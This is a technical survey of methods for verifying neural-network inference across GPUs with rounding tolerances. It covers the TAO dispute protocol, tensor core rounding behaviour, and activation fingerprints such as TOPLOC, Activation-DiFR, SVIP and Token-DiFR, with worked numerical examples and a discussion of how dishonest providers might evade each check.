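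Yao and colleagues measured how much honest runs differ across four GPU types (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). They ran 50 inputs through each model on all four. For every operator and input, they compared the outputs from each of the six pairs of GPU types and computed separate percentile profiles of the absolute and relative differences. At each percentile, they kept the largest value over all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3. The model's owner commits to these thresholds along with the weights.

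| Model | Typical measured difference | Typical theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | up to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

Yao and colleagues report that the theoretical bounds are 100 to 1,000 times as large as the measured thresholds for the two transformers. The difference is much smaller for ResNet-152. Looser bounds weaken security: deliberate changes that stayed within the theoretical bounds sometimes altered Qwen3-8B's answer, while changes within the measured thresholds never did. No honest run triggered a dispute, even with the safety factor reduced to 1.

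Such thresholds are less certain to hold on new inputs. Yao and colleagues report that their profiles were stable across the 50 inputs, but the figures they give are for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. False alarms depend more on the largest differences, which are the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets tolerances from the 95th percentile of errors in correct runs. These tolerances were typically about 200 times tighter than hand-picked ones, found more bugs and wrongly flagged 20 of 1,882 correct runs. But when Shi applied a similar rule, 1.5 times the 95th percentile, to three other kernel libraries, it flagged 31% to 41% of later correct runs. TAO's rule is more cautious because it triples the maximum observed error, but honest error can vary with the input by more than a factor of three. In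 Shi's simulations of one bf16 normalization kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of numbers close to zero.

Shi instead computes a separate acceptance region for each input. The tester writes a short reference program that specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format, and the software derives a bound for every output element. This method raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPU types. It caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four sets of fixed tolerances. But someone has to write a reference program for every operator and describe its rounding correctly.

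### Inherited error in the measured thresholds

TAO's measured thresholds have some slack beyond what the safety factor adds. The calibration compares runs of the whole model, so the recorded differences include error carried over from earlier operators. This is appropriate when a challenger compares its own full run with the provider's. At the end of a dispute, however, both sides have agreed on the inputs to one operator, so rerunning it produces only that operator's own error.

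With L = 0.9 in the previous section's recurrence, the difference between honest full runs settles at 10d, and tripling that gives a threshold of 30d. An honest rerun of one operator from agreed inputs differs by only about d, so a cheating provider could add another 29d at that operator and still pass. A second set of thresholds, measured by feeding the same recorded inputs to every GPU, would remove this slack.

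The theoretical bounds do not have this problem, since they include only error that arises within the operator. In measurements, the thresholds are still 100 to 1,000 times tighter than these bounds, even though they cover more sources of error.

### Hardware that does not follow the standard

All the theoretical bounds assume that the hardware rounds each basic operation to the nearest representable number, as the floating-point standard IEEE 754 prescribes by default, but tensor cores generally do not round this way. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out how these cores behave by testing them on carefully chosen inputs, and built software models that matched the chips bit for bit on millions of random inputs.

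A tensor core adds a block of products and the running total in a single operation. It aligns them all to the exponent of the largest, truncates each one to a fixed number of fractional bits, adds them, and truncates the sum to fp32. The block size and the number of bits depend on the chip and the input format.

| GPU | Products per block, 16-bit inputs | Fractional bits | Products per block, fp8 inputs | Fractional bits |
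|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | – |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Even a single chip can multiply fp8 numbers in two ways. The H100 has one instruction that multiplies them directly and another that first converts them to fp16, which keeps more bits.

Cutting off digits always moves a number towards zero, so when the terms have the same sign, the errors add up instead of cancelling and the √n argument no longer applies. Shi confirmed this bias on an A100 and an RTX PRO 6000 and derived a worst-case allowance for it. For 4,096 products on an A100, this allowance is 10,240u, or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ of the sum of the products' absolute values. That is 40 times the probabilistic bound and 2.5 times the supposed worst case.

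TAO avoids the problem by running its models in fp32 with TF32 switched off. In TF32 mode, tensor cores round the inputs of fp32 matrix operations to 11 significant bits. Cooper and colleagues warn that PyTorch's switch for TF32 does not affect kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language, so a computation that is nominally in fp32 can use tensor cores unnoticed. The GPU's ordinary fp32 multiply-add instructions follow the standard and gave the same bits on every generation that Cooper and colleagues tested. TAO's theoretical bounds are therefore well founded for its own experiments, but they would need a separate allowance for models served in bf16 or fp8.

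Correct rounding does not always make a bound reliable. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) examines programs that prove a network's classification cannot change when its input changes slightly. These programs bound the network's exact mathematical output, and Szász and colleagues proved that such a bound can fail to contain the output a real machine computes.

One example adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In fp32, this order gives 512, which is exact. If 2²⁴ is added before the ones, each 1 is only half the gap to the next fp32 number and is lost to rounding, so the total is 0. An interval computed by tracking rounding in the first order contains only 512. The worst-case bound used in TAO covers both results, because it holds for any order and allows an error of about 1,026 here. The probabilistic bound allows an error of only about 181, so an honest machine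 that returned 0 would be rejected.

Szász and colleagues built sums like this into an image classifier as hidden switches. On a GPU under PyTorch, one version classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten configurations of the proof programs they ran missed the hardest switch and another that responded to numerical precision. The provider cannot add such a switch during a dispute because the weights are already committed, but whoever made the model could have added one earlier. Calibration would reveal it only if it activated on some of the calibration machines and not on others. Szász and colleagues offer no fix, and they expect any sound method to need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network.

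### Recalibration for new hardware

Measured thresholds do not depend on IEEE 754, because they are based on what the machines actually do. But they cover only the machines that someone has measured. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU, kernel or library version can push honest results past the committed thresholds and cause disputes. They suggest listing the permitted configurations for each deployment and updating the thresholds when a new one appears. Optimizations that change the mathematics, such as quantization or approximate functions, have to be declared in the commitment and calibrated separately.

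Theoretical bounds that include tensor cores also need to be rechecked when the hardware or compiler changes. For each new GPU or compiler version, Shi runs a calibration that takes less than a minute. It compares every mathematical function the kernels use with fp64 on about four million inputs, and it estimates how many products the tensor core adds per block. If any error exceeds the assumed limit, testing stops. Passing is evidence, but not proof, that the limits hold. In a stress test on the A100 with one large product and many tiny ones, the errors reached nearly twice what an earlier version of the bound allowed.

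Adding a GPU type to TAO's calibration can only loosen the thresholds, because each threshold is a maximum over all pairs of GPU types. One unusually inaccurate chip would widen the tolerance for every provider, including those whose hardware matches the verifier's. TAO's commitment records the provider's device type, so each pair of GPU types could in principle have its own thresholds, but a provider could then claim to have used the least accurate chip to get looser ones.

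## Dispute games that look for the first step outside tolerance

Once the model's owner has committed to thresholds, a dispute game can look for the first step where the provider's result differs from an honest rerun by more than the thresholds allow, so it no longer needs matching hashes. The TAO protocol works this way. Yao and colleagues posted it in 2025 under the name NAO and published it at the computer systems conference EuroSys in 2026.

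Dispute games already settle disagreements about blockchain transactions, but they do not transfer easily to neural networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by two of TAO's designers, gives two reasons. The deployed systems run each program on a simulated processor and narrow a dispute to one processor instruction. They keep the memory in a Merkle tree, so every write requires recomputing a chain of hashes, which is too slow for the number of writes in a neural network. A simulated processor also cannot step through a GPU kernel, which carries out thousands of calculations at once.

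TAO therefore narrows the dispute to one operator, as Verde does. But Verde's referee must compute that operator itself, and Allen and colleagues point out that a large matrix multiplication is too large for a program on a blockchain to compute. So TAO has to find the disputed operator despite rounding differences and then judge it without making the referee run it.

### From commitment to challenge

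Before the model goes into service, its owner converts it into a list of operators in a fixed order and records which operators feed into which. The owner then publishes three Merkle roots, one each for the weights, the operator graph and the thresholds.

When a customer submits an input x, the provider runs the model, returns the output y and publishes

C = H(weights root ‖ graph root ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ metadata),

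where H is SHA-256 and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The metadata record the GPU type, the kernel versions, the number formats and the length of the challenge window, the period during which anyone may object. A coordinator holds the customer's payment and the provider's deposit. In the prototype the coordinator is a program on an Ethereum test network, though a trusted company could fill the same role.

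If nobody objects before the window closes, the coordinator releases the payment and the result becomes final. The customer can read the answer immediately but has to wait before treating it as final. *Game of Coding* (2026), which studies verification among self-interested parties, notes that such windows often last several days. Verifiers also need access to the input throughout the window, so the customer cannot keep it secret from them.

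A verifier checks the result by running the whole model on x. If its output differs from y by more than the thresholds allow, the verifier can put down its own deposit and become a challenger.

### The search

The provider cuts the list of operators into N consecutive slices. For each slice, it publishes the start and end positions, a hash of the input arrays, a hash of the output arrays, and Merkle proofs that the slice's operators and weights belong to the committed model.

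The challenger needs the arrays as well as their hashes. It checks that the arrays match the published hashes, reruns the slices and compares the outputs. For every output array, it computes the percentile profiles of the absolute and relative differences and divides each value by its committed threshold. A slice is outside tolerance if any of these ratios exceeds 1.

The challenger names the first slice whose output is outside tolerance. This means it accepts all the earlier slices, and therefore the input to the named slice. The provider cuts that slice into N smaller ones, and the two repeat these steps until one operator is left. A model with 4,096 operators needs twelve rounds if N is 2 and four if N is 8.

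In the ordinary game, the referee compares both parties' hashes to decide which half to pursue. TAO's coordinator cannot measure the distance between two arrays from their hashes, so it follows the challenger's choice without checking it. A challenger who picks a slice that the provider computed correctly loses its deposit, because the search then leads to a correctly computed operator.

### Rerunning from the provider's inputs

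The result of the search depends on where each rerun starts. Suppose a computation starts from 0 and adds 100 at each of four steps. The verifier's machine gets 100, 200, 300 and 400, while rounding on the provider's machine adds an extra 1 at every step. The tolerance is 3.

| Step | Honest provider | Verifier's own run | Difference | Rerun from the provider's previous value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
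| 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 202 | 200 | 2 | 201 | 1 |
| 3 | 303 | 300 | 3 | 302 | 1 |
| 4 | 404 | 400 | 4 | 403 | 1 |

When the two independent runs are compared, the honest provider falls outside tolerance at step 4, even though that step added no more error than step 1. Rerunning each step from the provider's committed input removes the inherited error and leaves a difference of 1 at every step.

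Suppose the provider adds 10 at step 3, so its values are 101, 202, 313 and 414. Rerunning each step from its committed input gives 100, 201, 302 and 413. The differences are 1, 1, 11 and 1, so only step 3 is outside tolerance. The independent runs differ by 1, 2, 13 and 14. These differences also first exceed the tolerance at step 3, but only because the provider cheated before the honest differences had added up to more than the tolerance. If the computation had six steps and the provider added 10 at the last one, the independent runs would differ by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16. The challenger would accuse step 4, and the provider would win the dispute because the final check would find a difference of only 1 there.

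The provider's original commitment covers the input and the output but none of the values in between, so a cheater can try to invent values during the dispute that hide the fault. Take the four-step case with N = 2. The provider publishes 202 for the state after step 2. The challenger reruns steps 1 and 2 and gets 200, which is within tolerance, then reruns steps 3 and 4 from 202 and gets 402 instead of 414. In the next round, the provider could claim that step 3 gave 303. Step 3 would then pass, but the fault would move to step 4, which would have to lead from 303 to 414 when an honest rerun gives 403. To escape, the provider would have to spread the deviation of 14 across the steps without exceeding the tolerance of 3 at any of them, but four steps allow a total of at most 12.

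Yao and colleagues do not specify where the challenger's reruns start during the search. They write that the challenger "re-executes" each slice and that an excessive difference lies "within or upstream" of that slice. "Upstream" fits a comparison of independent runs, in which errors carry over from earlier steps. At the last operator, however, everyone starts from the agreed input. The starting point may matter little for the networks they tested, where differences hardly grew with depth and the thresholds already included inherited error. It would matter much more in a computation where small differences grow from step to step.

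Starting from committed inputs reduces the noise to that of a single step only in the last round. In the example, an honest slice of two steps differs by 2 and an honest slice of four steps differs by 4, which is already outside tolerance. The early rounds therefore need wider limits than the final check, but TAO uses the same thresholds for both.

### Deciding about the last operator

When the search ends, both sides agree on one operator, its weights and its input, and dispute only its output. The challenger reruns the operator and chooses one of two checks.

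If any number in the provider's output differs from the challenger's by more than the theoretical bound, the challenger demands a cryptographic proof. The provider must prove that it ran the operator in fp32 with a reference method, calculated the bound with the agreed formula, and confirmed that every number in its disputed output is within that bound. The coordinator only verifies the proof. If the provider cannot supply a valid one, it loses. Such proofs take a lot of computation, but this one covers a single operator instead of the whole model.

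If the output is within the theoretical bound, the challenger can call for a committee vote instead. Each member of a randomly drawn committee reruns the operator from the agreed input and compares the differences with the measured thresholds. The committee then decides by majority vote.

The proof doesn't require trusting anyone, but it assumes that the provider's hardware rounds as IEEE 754 prescribes. An honest provider whose GPU used tensor cores could therefore fail the check. For transformers, the check is also much looser than the measured thresholds.

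The committee applies the tighter limits, but the customer has to trust that most committee members are honest, that nobody has manipulated the draw, and that the calibration covered the hardware in use. The customer also relies on thresholds that the model's owner measured. An owner who also sells access to the model would benefit from loose thresholds, though anyone with the same GPU types can repeat the measurements.

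### An honest majority and a single right answer

Requiring an honest majority is a loss, because the ordinary game needs only one honest party. *Game of Coding* lists needing only one honest party among the main advantages of optimistic verification, which accepts results unless someone objects. It also concludes that optimistic verification does not work for approximate computing, because honest parties disagree. TAO is a counterexample to that conclusion, but its tighter check needs an honest majority, since one honest challenger can start a dispute but cannot win the committee vote alone.

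If 30% of the pool is dishonest, a randomly chosen committee of 5 has a dishonest majority about 16% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 2.6% of the time. These figures assume that the other members rerun the disputed operator before voting. In a dispute, TAO pays members a fixed fee whatever the outcome, so they have no financial reason to favour either side. But a member who votes without rerunning the operator earns the same fee as one who reruns it. Yao and colleagues test only attacks by the provider and assume that everyone else follows the protocol.

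Together, the two checks limit how large a deviation a dishonest committee can accept. If a provider's deviation exceeds the theoretical bound, an honest challenger will demand the proof, and the committee never votes. But the checks don't protect an honest provider from a dishonest committee, because the challenger alone chooses which check to use. A dishonest challenger can take a valid result to the committee, which can then vote to take the provider's deposit.

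Even so, relying on TAO's committee takes less computation than having several providers run every job and accepting the majority's answer, because the committee reruns only one operator, and only when a dispute reaches it.

Another objection is that TAO does not establish the right answer, whereas Verde's referee does when one of the providers is honest. A verdict for the provider in TAO means only that its output lies in the acceptance region, which also contains many other outputs. Committee members can vote differently in good faith on an output near the edge of that region, because one may measure its deviation at 0.99 of the threshold and another, on a different GPU, at 1.01.

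However, the single right answer in an exact game is partly a convention, because it comes from one prescribed order of additions, which need not be more accurate than another. The exact game's advantage is that it leaves no tolerance for a cheater to exploit. TAO gives up that advantage so that providers can use ordinary kernels on different GPU types.

### Choices between tokens or experts

Some operators choose among options, such as by picking the token with the highest logit or the experts with the highest scores. A numerical tolerance can't be applied to the difference between two tokens. Suppose the provider's logits for "know" and "have" are 20.02 and 20.01, while the challenger's are 20.01 and 20.02. If one slice both calculates the logits and picks the token, the challenger's rerun produces a different token and the slice appears badly wrong, even though each logit differs by only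 0.01.

The apparent fault vanishes when the search separates the two operators. The logits differ by only 0.01, and picking the larger of the provider's committed logits gives "know" on every machine because comparing two numbers involves no rounding, so a challenger who started this dispute would lose. The parties could avoid such disputes by always ending a slice just before a choice, or the challenger could reuse the provider's choices in its own rerun.

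Committed inputs also fix a weakness in the tie-breaking rule that Yao and colleagues suggest, where two honest runs can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If everyone applies the rule to the provider's committed scores, they all get the same lead, so only one choice is correct. However, a provider that can shift its scores within the tolerance can then influence which option wins.

Many services sample tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Allen and colleagues note that the parties can then include the random seed in the committed input or derive it from a public source. With the seed fixed, the sampling rule gives one token for any set of committed probabilities, as long as everyone does the sampling arithmetic the same way.

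### Answers and training runs with many steps

A language model generates an answer of 1,000 tokens in about 1,000 passes, and a training run can have far more steps. For such work, Yao and colleagues propose a game that finds the earliest step outside tolerance and then the operator within that step. The provider builds a Merkle tree over the states after each step, such as the logits after each token or the weights after each training update. Finding one token among 1,000 by halving would add ten rounds.

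This order also lets the early part of a long answer become final while later tokens are still open to challenge. However, the provider must commit to the KV cache as well as the logits so that the rerun of one token can start from committed inputs. Otherwise the challenger must rebuild the cache from the earlier tokens, which adds rounding differences to the comparison. In the 2025 version of the paper, Yao and colleagues described the extension to many steps as ongoing work, and they tested Qwen3-8B only on predicting a single next token.

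Saving every state of a training run would take too much storage. In Verde, the parties save a limited number of checkpoints, and if a dispute arises, they rerun the disputed interval and save more closely spaced ones. Arun and colleagues estimate that with 20 checkpoints at each level, a provider reruns less than 6% of the training during a dispute. Storing the fp32 weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 20 checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the rerun falls to about 1%, but the storage rises to a few terabytes.

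Even with a tolerance, the provider must be able to repeat its own computation exactly. When it reruns its work to produce finer checkpoints, the last one must match the hash it has already published, and a one-bit difference would change that hash. The same problem arises within a single pass if the provider has not kept all the intermediate arrays. This is probably why Yao and colleagues use the libraries' deterministic settings during ordinary service, so that a run repeats exactly on the same machine and only comparisons between machines need a tolerance. The provider may also have to recreate the original batch size.

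### What a dispute costs

The deterministic settings increased Qwen3-8B's response time by 0.3% in a test with 100 inputs. Publishing an unchallenged result used about 227,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation and storage. Yao and colleagues also measured complete disputes with two slices per round.

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's computation, in forward passes | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
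| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |

Gas use depends on the number of rounds and hardly at all on model size. Each additional round uses about 89,000 gas, so roughly half of the total is a fixed amount that any dispute uses.

The challenger's computation stays near one forward pass because the slices shrink. If all operators took the same amount of computation, rerunning one half in each round would take half a pass, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of about one. The actual total varies because a few operators do much of the computation. It also assumes that the challenger reruns only one half and infers whether the other passes. That inference is safe with exact hashes, but with a tolerance, a whole slice can fail while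 both halves pass. Checking both halves in every round would take about two passes.

The table leaves out other work and delays. The challenger has already run the whole model once to discover the discrepancy, and verifiers have to do the same for every honest result they check. The computation figures cover the challenger's work but not the provider's cryptographic proof. Yao and colleagues also ignored network delays, which could be considerable because the challenger needs whole arrays from the provider. An array of 4,096 fp32 numbers for each of 1,000 tokens takes 16 megabytes.

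Using more slices per round shortens the dispute. For BERT-large, the number of rounds fell from about 11 with two slices to about 3 with twelve or more. The total time fell sharply up to about six slices, then levelled off because the first round covers the whole model and takes most of the time. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices.

All these results come from models running in fp32 on four Nvidia GPU types, with TF32, approximate mathematical functions and automatic kernel selection switched off. The weights and the operator graph were public, so anyone could act as a challenger. A company that keeps its weights secret could use TAO only with verifiers it allows to see them. The 0.3% compares two ways of running the model in fp32, so it does not include the overhead of switching from a lower-precision format. A service that now uses bf16 would need either twice the memory for its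 weights or new thresholds and bounds for bf16.

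## Compact fingerprints of activations and comparison of sampled tokens

A TAO challenger needs whole arrays of activations from the provider, which is too much data to send with every answer from a language model. The provider can instead attach a fingerprint, a short summary of activations that stays comparable when the activations change slightly. Alternatively, the verifier can use the tokens of the answer as evidence, which requires no extra data. In both methods, the verifier runs the model over the finished text, compares the results and decides alone, without a dispute game, so customers must either trust the verifier or do the checking themselves.

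### Why rounding before hashing is not enough

A SHA-256 hash of the activations would be short but useless, because honest runs nearly always differ in a few bits and any difference changes the hash. Rounding the activations before hashing doesn't reliably fix this, because two nearly equal values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to one decimal place, 0.449 becomes 0.4 and 0.451 becomes 0.5. Even if only 1% of values straddle a boundary, the hashes of a set of 128 values match in just 28% of cases.

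A small change in the activations changes a locality-sensitive fingerprint only slightly, or changes only a few of its entries, so the verifier can measure the difference and apply a tolerance. But many different sets of activations fit the same fingerprint. The provider can still publish an ordinary hash of the fingerprint as a commitment, because the fingerprint stays fixed once computed.

### TOPLOC's polynomial

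TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, builds its fingerprint from the last hidden state, the last layer's vector of activations, from which the model computes its logits. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values and their positions.

A plain list of positions and values would take at least four bytes per entry. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as x and the value as y, so the positions don't have to be sent. The verifier uses its own copy of the model to find the positions of the largest values, then evaluates the polynomial at those positions to recover the provider's values.

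The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so each number is replaced by its remainder after division by the prime, which keeps every coefficient small and exact. Suppose the prime is 17 and the three largest activations are at positions 5, 12 and 20, with values 3, 9 and 4. Modulo 17, a polynomial has only 17 possible inputs, so position 20 does not fit. The provider replaces each position with its remainder after division by a second number, chosen so that all the remainders differ. Here 6 works because the remainders are 5, 0 and 2, but 7 does not, because 5 and 12 both leave 5.

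The provider now needs a polynomial P(x) = ax² + bx + c with P(5) = 3, P(0) = 9 and P(2) = 4. The value at 0 gives c = 9. The other two conditions, modulo 17, are

4a + 2b + 9 = 4

25a + 5b + 9 = 3

and their solution is a = 1, b = 4. Hence

P(x) = x² + 4x + 9.

As a check, P(5) = 54 = 3 × 17 + 3 and P(2) = 21 = 17 + 4. The provider sends the coefficients 1, 4 and 9 and the divisor 6.

If the verifier finds the same three positions, it recovers 3, 9 and 4 and compares them with its own values. If rounding has changed which activation comes third, the verifier might have position 13 in place of 20. Dividing 13 by 6 leaves a remainder of 1, and P(1) = 14. This number is unrelated to the activation at position 13, so that comparison fails, but the other two positions still give the right values. A wrong position therefore makes one comparison out of 128 fail, whereas it would make an ordinary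 hash fail to match entirely. Occasionally a wrong position goes unnoticed. Position 18, for example, leaves a remainder of 0, as position 12 does, so it returns the value for position 12. The real divisor is much larger than 6, which makes such coincidences rare.

In the real scheme, the provider reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as a whole number. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each and the divisor takes two more, so the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer take about 8 kilobytes, which is more than the text but about a thousandth of the size of the raw activations.

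### The three thresholds

The verifier splits each recovered value into its exponent and its mantissa (the stored significand bits, which in bf16 are a number from 0 to 127). It counts how many of the 128 exponents differ from its own. Where the exponents agree, it takes the difference between the mantissas. For bf16, Ong and colleagues accept the fingerprint if

- at most 38 exponents differ,
- the mean mantissa difference is at most 10, and
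- the median mantissa difference is at most 8.

A mantissa difference of 8 is between 3% and 6% of the value, so the tolerance for any single activation is loose. The check is strong because it compares 128 activations. If a provider sent random coefficients, each recovered exponent would match with a probability of about 1 in 256, so typically 127 or all 128 exponents would differ.

Exponents from two honest runs can differ for two reasons. An activation near the cut-off may be among the 128 largest in one run but not in the other, as in the example with position 13. A value close to a power of two may also fall just below it in one run and reach it in the other. For example, 1.9921875 and 2 are neighbours in bf16 but have different exponents.

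Using only the largest values keeps such mismatches rare, because cancellation in the residual stream mainly distorts the small ones. The largest activations are also hard to guess without running the model, since a cheater would have to get both their positions and their values right.

Ong and colleagues found that up to 20 of the 128 exponents differed when an honest provider and the verifier used different GPU types, and up to 28 differed when they used different attention kernels. The choice of software therefore had a larger effect than the choice of chip. The threshold of 38 is only about 1.4 times the worst case, a much smaller margin than TAO's factor of 3. Their experiments produced no false alarms, but an unfamiliar kernel would cause one if it produced just eleven more mismatches than the worst case.

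TOPLOC uses the same three thresholds for every model in bf16. This makes it easy to deploy, because new models need no calibration, but the thresholds must be loose enough for the noisiest model. Karvonen and colleagues object that a single global threshold is too coarse to detect small deviations such as quantization.

### Random projections

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, uses all the activations instead of the largest ones. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same k directions, at right angles to each other, in the space of activations. For a hidden state a with D entries, the fingerprint is the list of its k coordinates along those directions:

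f = Pa,

where P is a matrix with k rows and D columns. The verifier computes its own fingerprint f′ from its own hidden state and measures the distance ‖f − f′‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose D = 4 and k = 2, with the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). If the provider's activations are (3, 1, 2, 0) and the verifier's are (3.01, 1, 1.99, 0), the fingerprints are (3, 1) and (3, 1.01). The two errors cancel along the first direction but produce a difference of 0.01 along the second. The distance between the activations is about 0.014, so the squared distance between the fingerprints is half the squared distance between the activations.

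That half is typical, because k random directions keep an average share k/D of the squared distance. The result varies less around this average as k grows. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances in this sense. For a single token, the squared distance typically differs from this average by about 50% with k = 8 and about 25% with k = 32. The verifier can reduce this variation further by averaging over several tokens.

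The distance varies continuously, and the verifier sets its threshold by measuring honest runs of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues compared how much data the two fingerprints need for a difficult task, detecting that a provider stores its KV cache in fp8 instead of bf16. They varied how many numbers each fingerprint contained and how many of every 32 tokens had a fingerprint. The table shows the bytes per token needed for an AUC of 0.999, calculated over false alarm rates below 1%. AUC measures how well a score separates honest from dishonest runs, and 1 is perfect.

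| Model | Provider's GPU | Verifier's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needs about half as much data as TOPLOC when the GPUs match and less than a quarter as much when they do not, possibly because each number in its fingerprint depends on every activation. The hardware matters more than the choice of method. For the same model, using different GPU types increases the data Activation-DiFR needs about 26-fold, because the verifier needs much more evidence to distinguish a small deviation from the larger noise between honest runs.

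The comparison differs slightly from how people use TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues averaged its scores and fitted new thresholds instead of using the thresholds 38, 10 and 8. They also counted one byte for each number sent, although TOPLOC's encoding uses two. If both methods needed two bytes per number, all the figures would double and the ratios would stay the same.

### A trained fingerprint

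Both of these fingerprints require a verifier who can run the model, but an earlier design does not. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, trained a small network to turn a model's last hidden states into a vector of about 4 kilobytes, and a second network to predict a label from that vector. The label depends only on the prompt and a secret that the customer holds. The prediction is accurate if the hidden states come from the right model and poor otherwise. Checking takes the customer less than a hundredth of a second per prompt and about 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory. In tests with five models, the check rejected fewer than 5% of honest answers and accepted fewer than 3% of dishonest ones.

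Without the secret, a provider could compute the label and search for a vector that produces it, without running any language model. This attack worked 99.9% of the time. A provider can also train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble those of the right model. For Llama-2-13B, the adapter fooled the check less than half the time when the provider had seen at most 400 prompts under the same secret, so Sun and colleagues replace the secret after a few hundred prompts. A trusted platform must issue the secrets and retrain the networks from time to time. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR need no such training, but their verifier must do far more computation.

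### Checking by prefill

That computation is still much less than the original run. Decoding must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and these take up 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model in bf16. A server shares each read across all the requests in a batch, but much of the chip's arithmetic capacity can still lie idle. A verifier who already has all 1,000 tokens of an answer can process them together, so that each weight read from memory is used for all of them.

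Estimates of how much faster checking is than generation vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues give a factor of three to five for typical throughput in practice, while Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that checking can be up to 100 times faster. The difference probably depends mainly on how efficiently the provider decodes, since small batches leave more capacity unused.

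Prefill takes less compute than decoding, which also helps a cheating provider. The provider can generate the answer with a small model, then run the right model over the finished text in one pass to compute a valid fingerprint. Suppose decoding takes 100 units of compute with the right model and 10 with the small one. If prefill with the right model takes a fifth to a third as much compute as decoding, the fraud takes 30 to 43 units in total.

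Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe fingerprints as evidence of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". A valid fingerprint shows that the activations match the text, so somebody has run the right model over it, but not that the model generated the text. They also argue that a cheater gains nothing, because it must still run the correct model and so use the resources it wanted to save. That is true of memory, since the cheater has to hold the full model, but their own estimate of prefill speed implies that it can avoid much of the computation.

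SVIP has a similar gap. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the fingerprint is computed from the hidden states of the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the answer. A provider could process the prompt with the right model and generate the answer with a cheaper one.

### Sampling with a shared seed

To show that the output tokens came from the model, the verifier has to repeat the token selection. This is simple under greedy decoding, but when a service samples at random, the verifier needs the provider's random seed, as in a dispute over a sampled token. Token-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, relies on such a shared seed.

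Most modern servers sample with the Gumbel-Max trick. For each candidate token i with logit ℓᵢ, the server draws a random number gᵢ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total

sᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The temperature T sets how much the noise matters. This procedure gives each token exactly its softmax probability. To see why, write gᵢ as −ln Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. The token with the highest total is then the one with the smallest value of Eᵢ/exp(ℓᵢ/T). That quantity is itself a waiting time, for an event that happens at the rate exp(ℓᵢ/T). When several random events compete to happen first, each wins with a probability proportional to its rate, and so token i wins with probability

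exp(ℓᵢ/T) / (exp(ℓ₁/T) + exp(ℓ₂/T) + …),

which is the softmax.

A computer generates all the gᵢ from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed and the sampling program can reproduce them exactly. Only the logits then differ between the two parties. The verifier processes the provider's text in one pass, adds the same noise to its own logits and compares the token it would choose at each position with the provider's token.

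### The score of a mismatched token

If the tokens agree, the score for that position is 0. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the highest total and the total of the provider's token, both calculated from the verifier's logits. In this example the temperature is 1:

| Token | Noise | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total | Provider's logit | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 0.30 | 20.00 | 20.30 | 19.99 | 20.29 |
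| have | 0.40 | 19.88 | 20.28 | 19.90 | 20.30 |
| think | 0.20 | 18.70 | 18.90 | 18.70 | 18.90 |

The provider honestly picks "have", while the verifier would have picked "know". The score is 20.30 − 20.28 = 0.02, so shifting the two logits by 0.01 each in opposite directions could reverse the choice. If the provider had sent "think", the score would have been 1.40, and rounding in an honest computation would have had to move the logits of "know" and "think" by a combined 1.40.

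Knowing the seed makes this test much stricter than checking whether a token is plausible. If these were the only three candidates, "think" would have a probability of 13%, and a verifier without the seed would have no reason to reject it.

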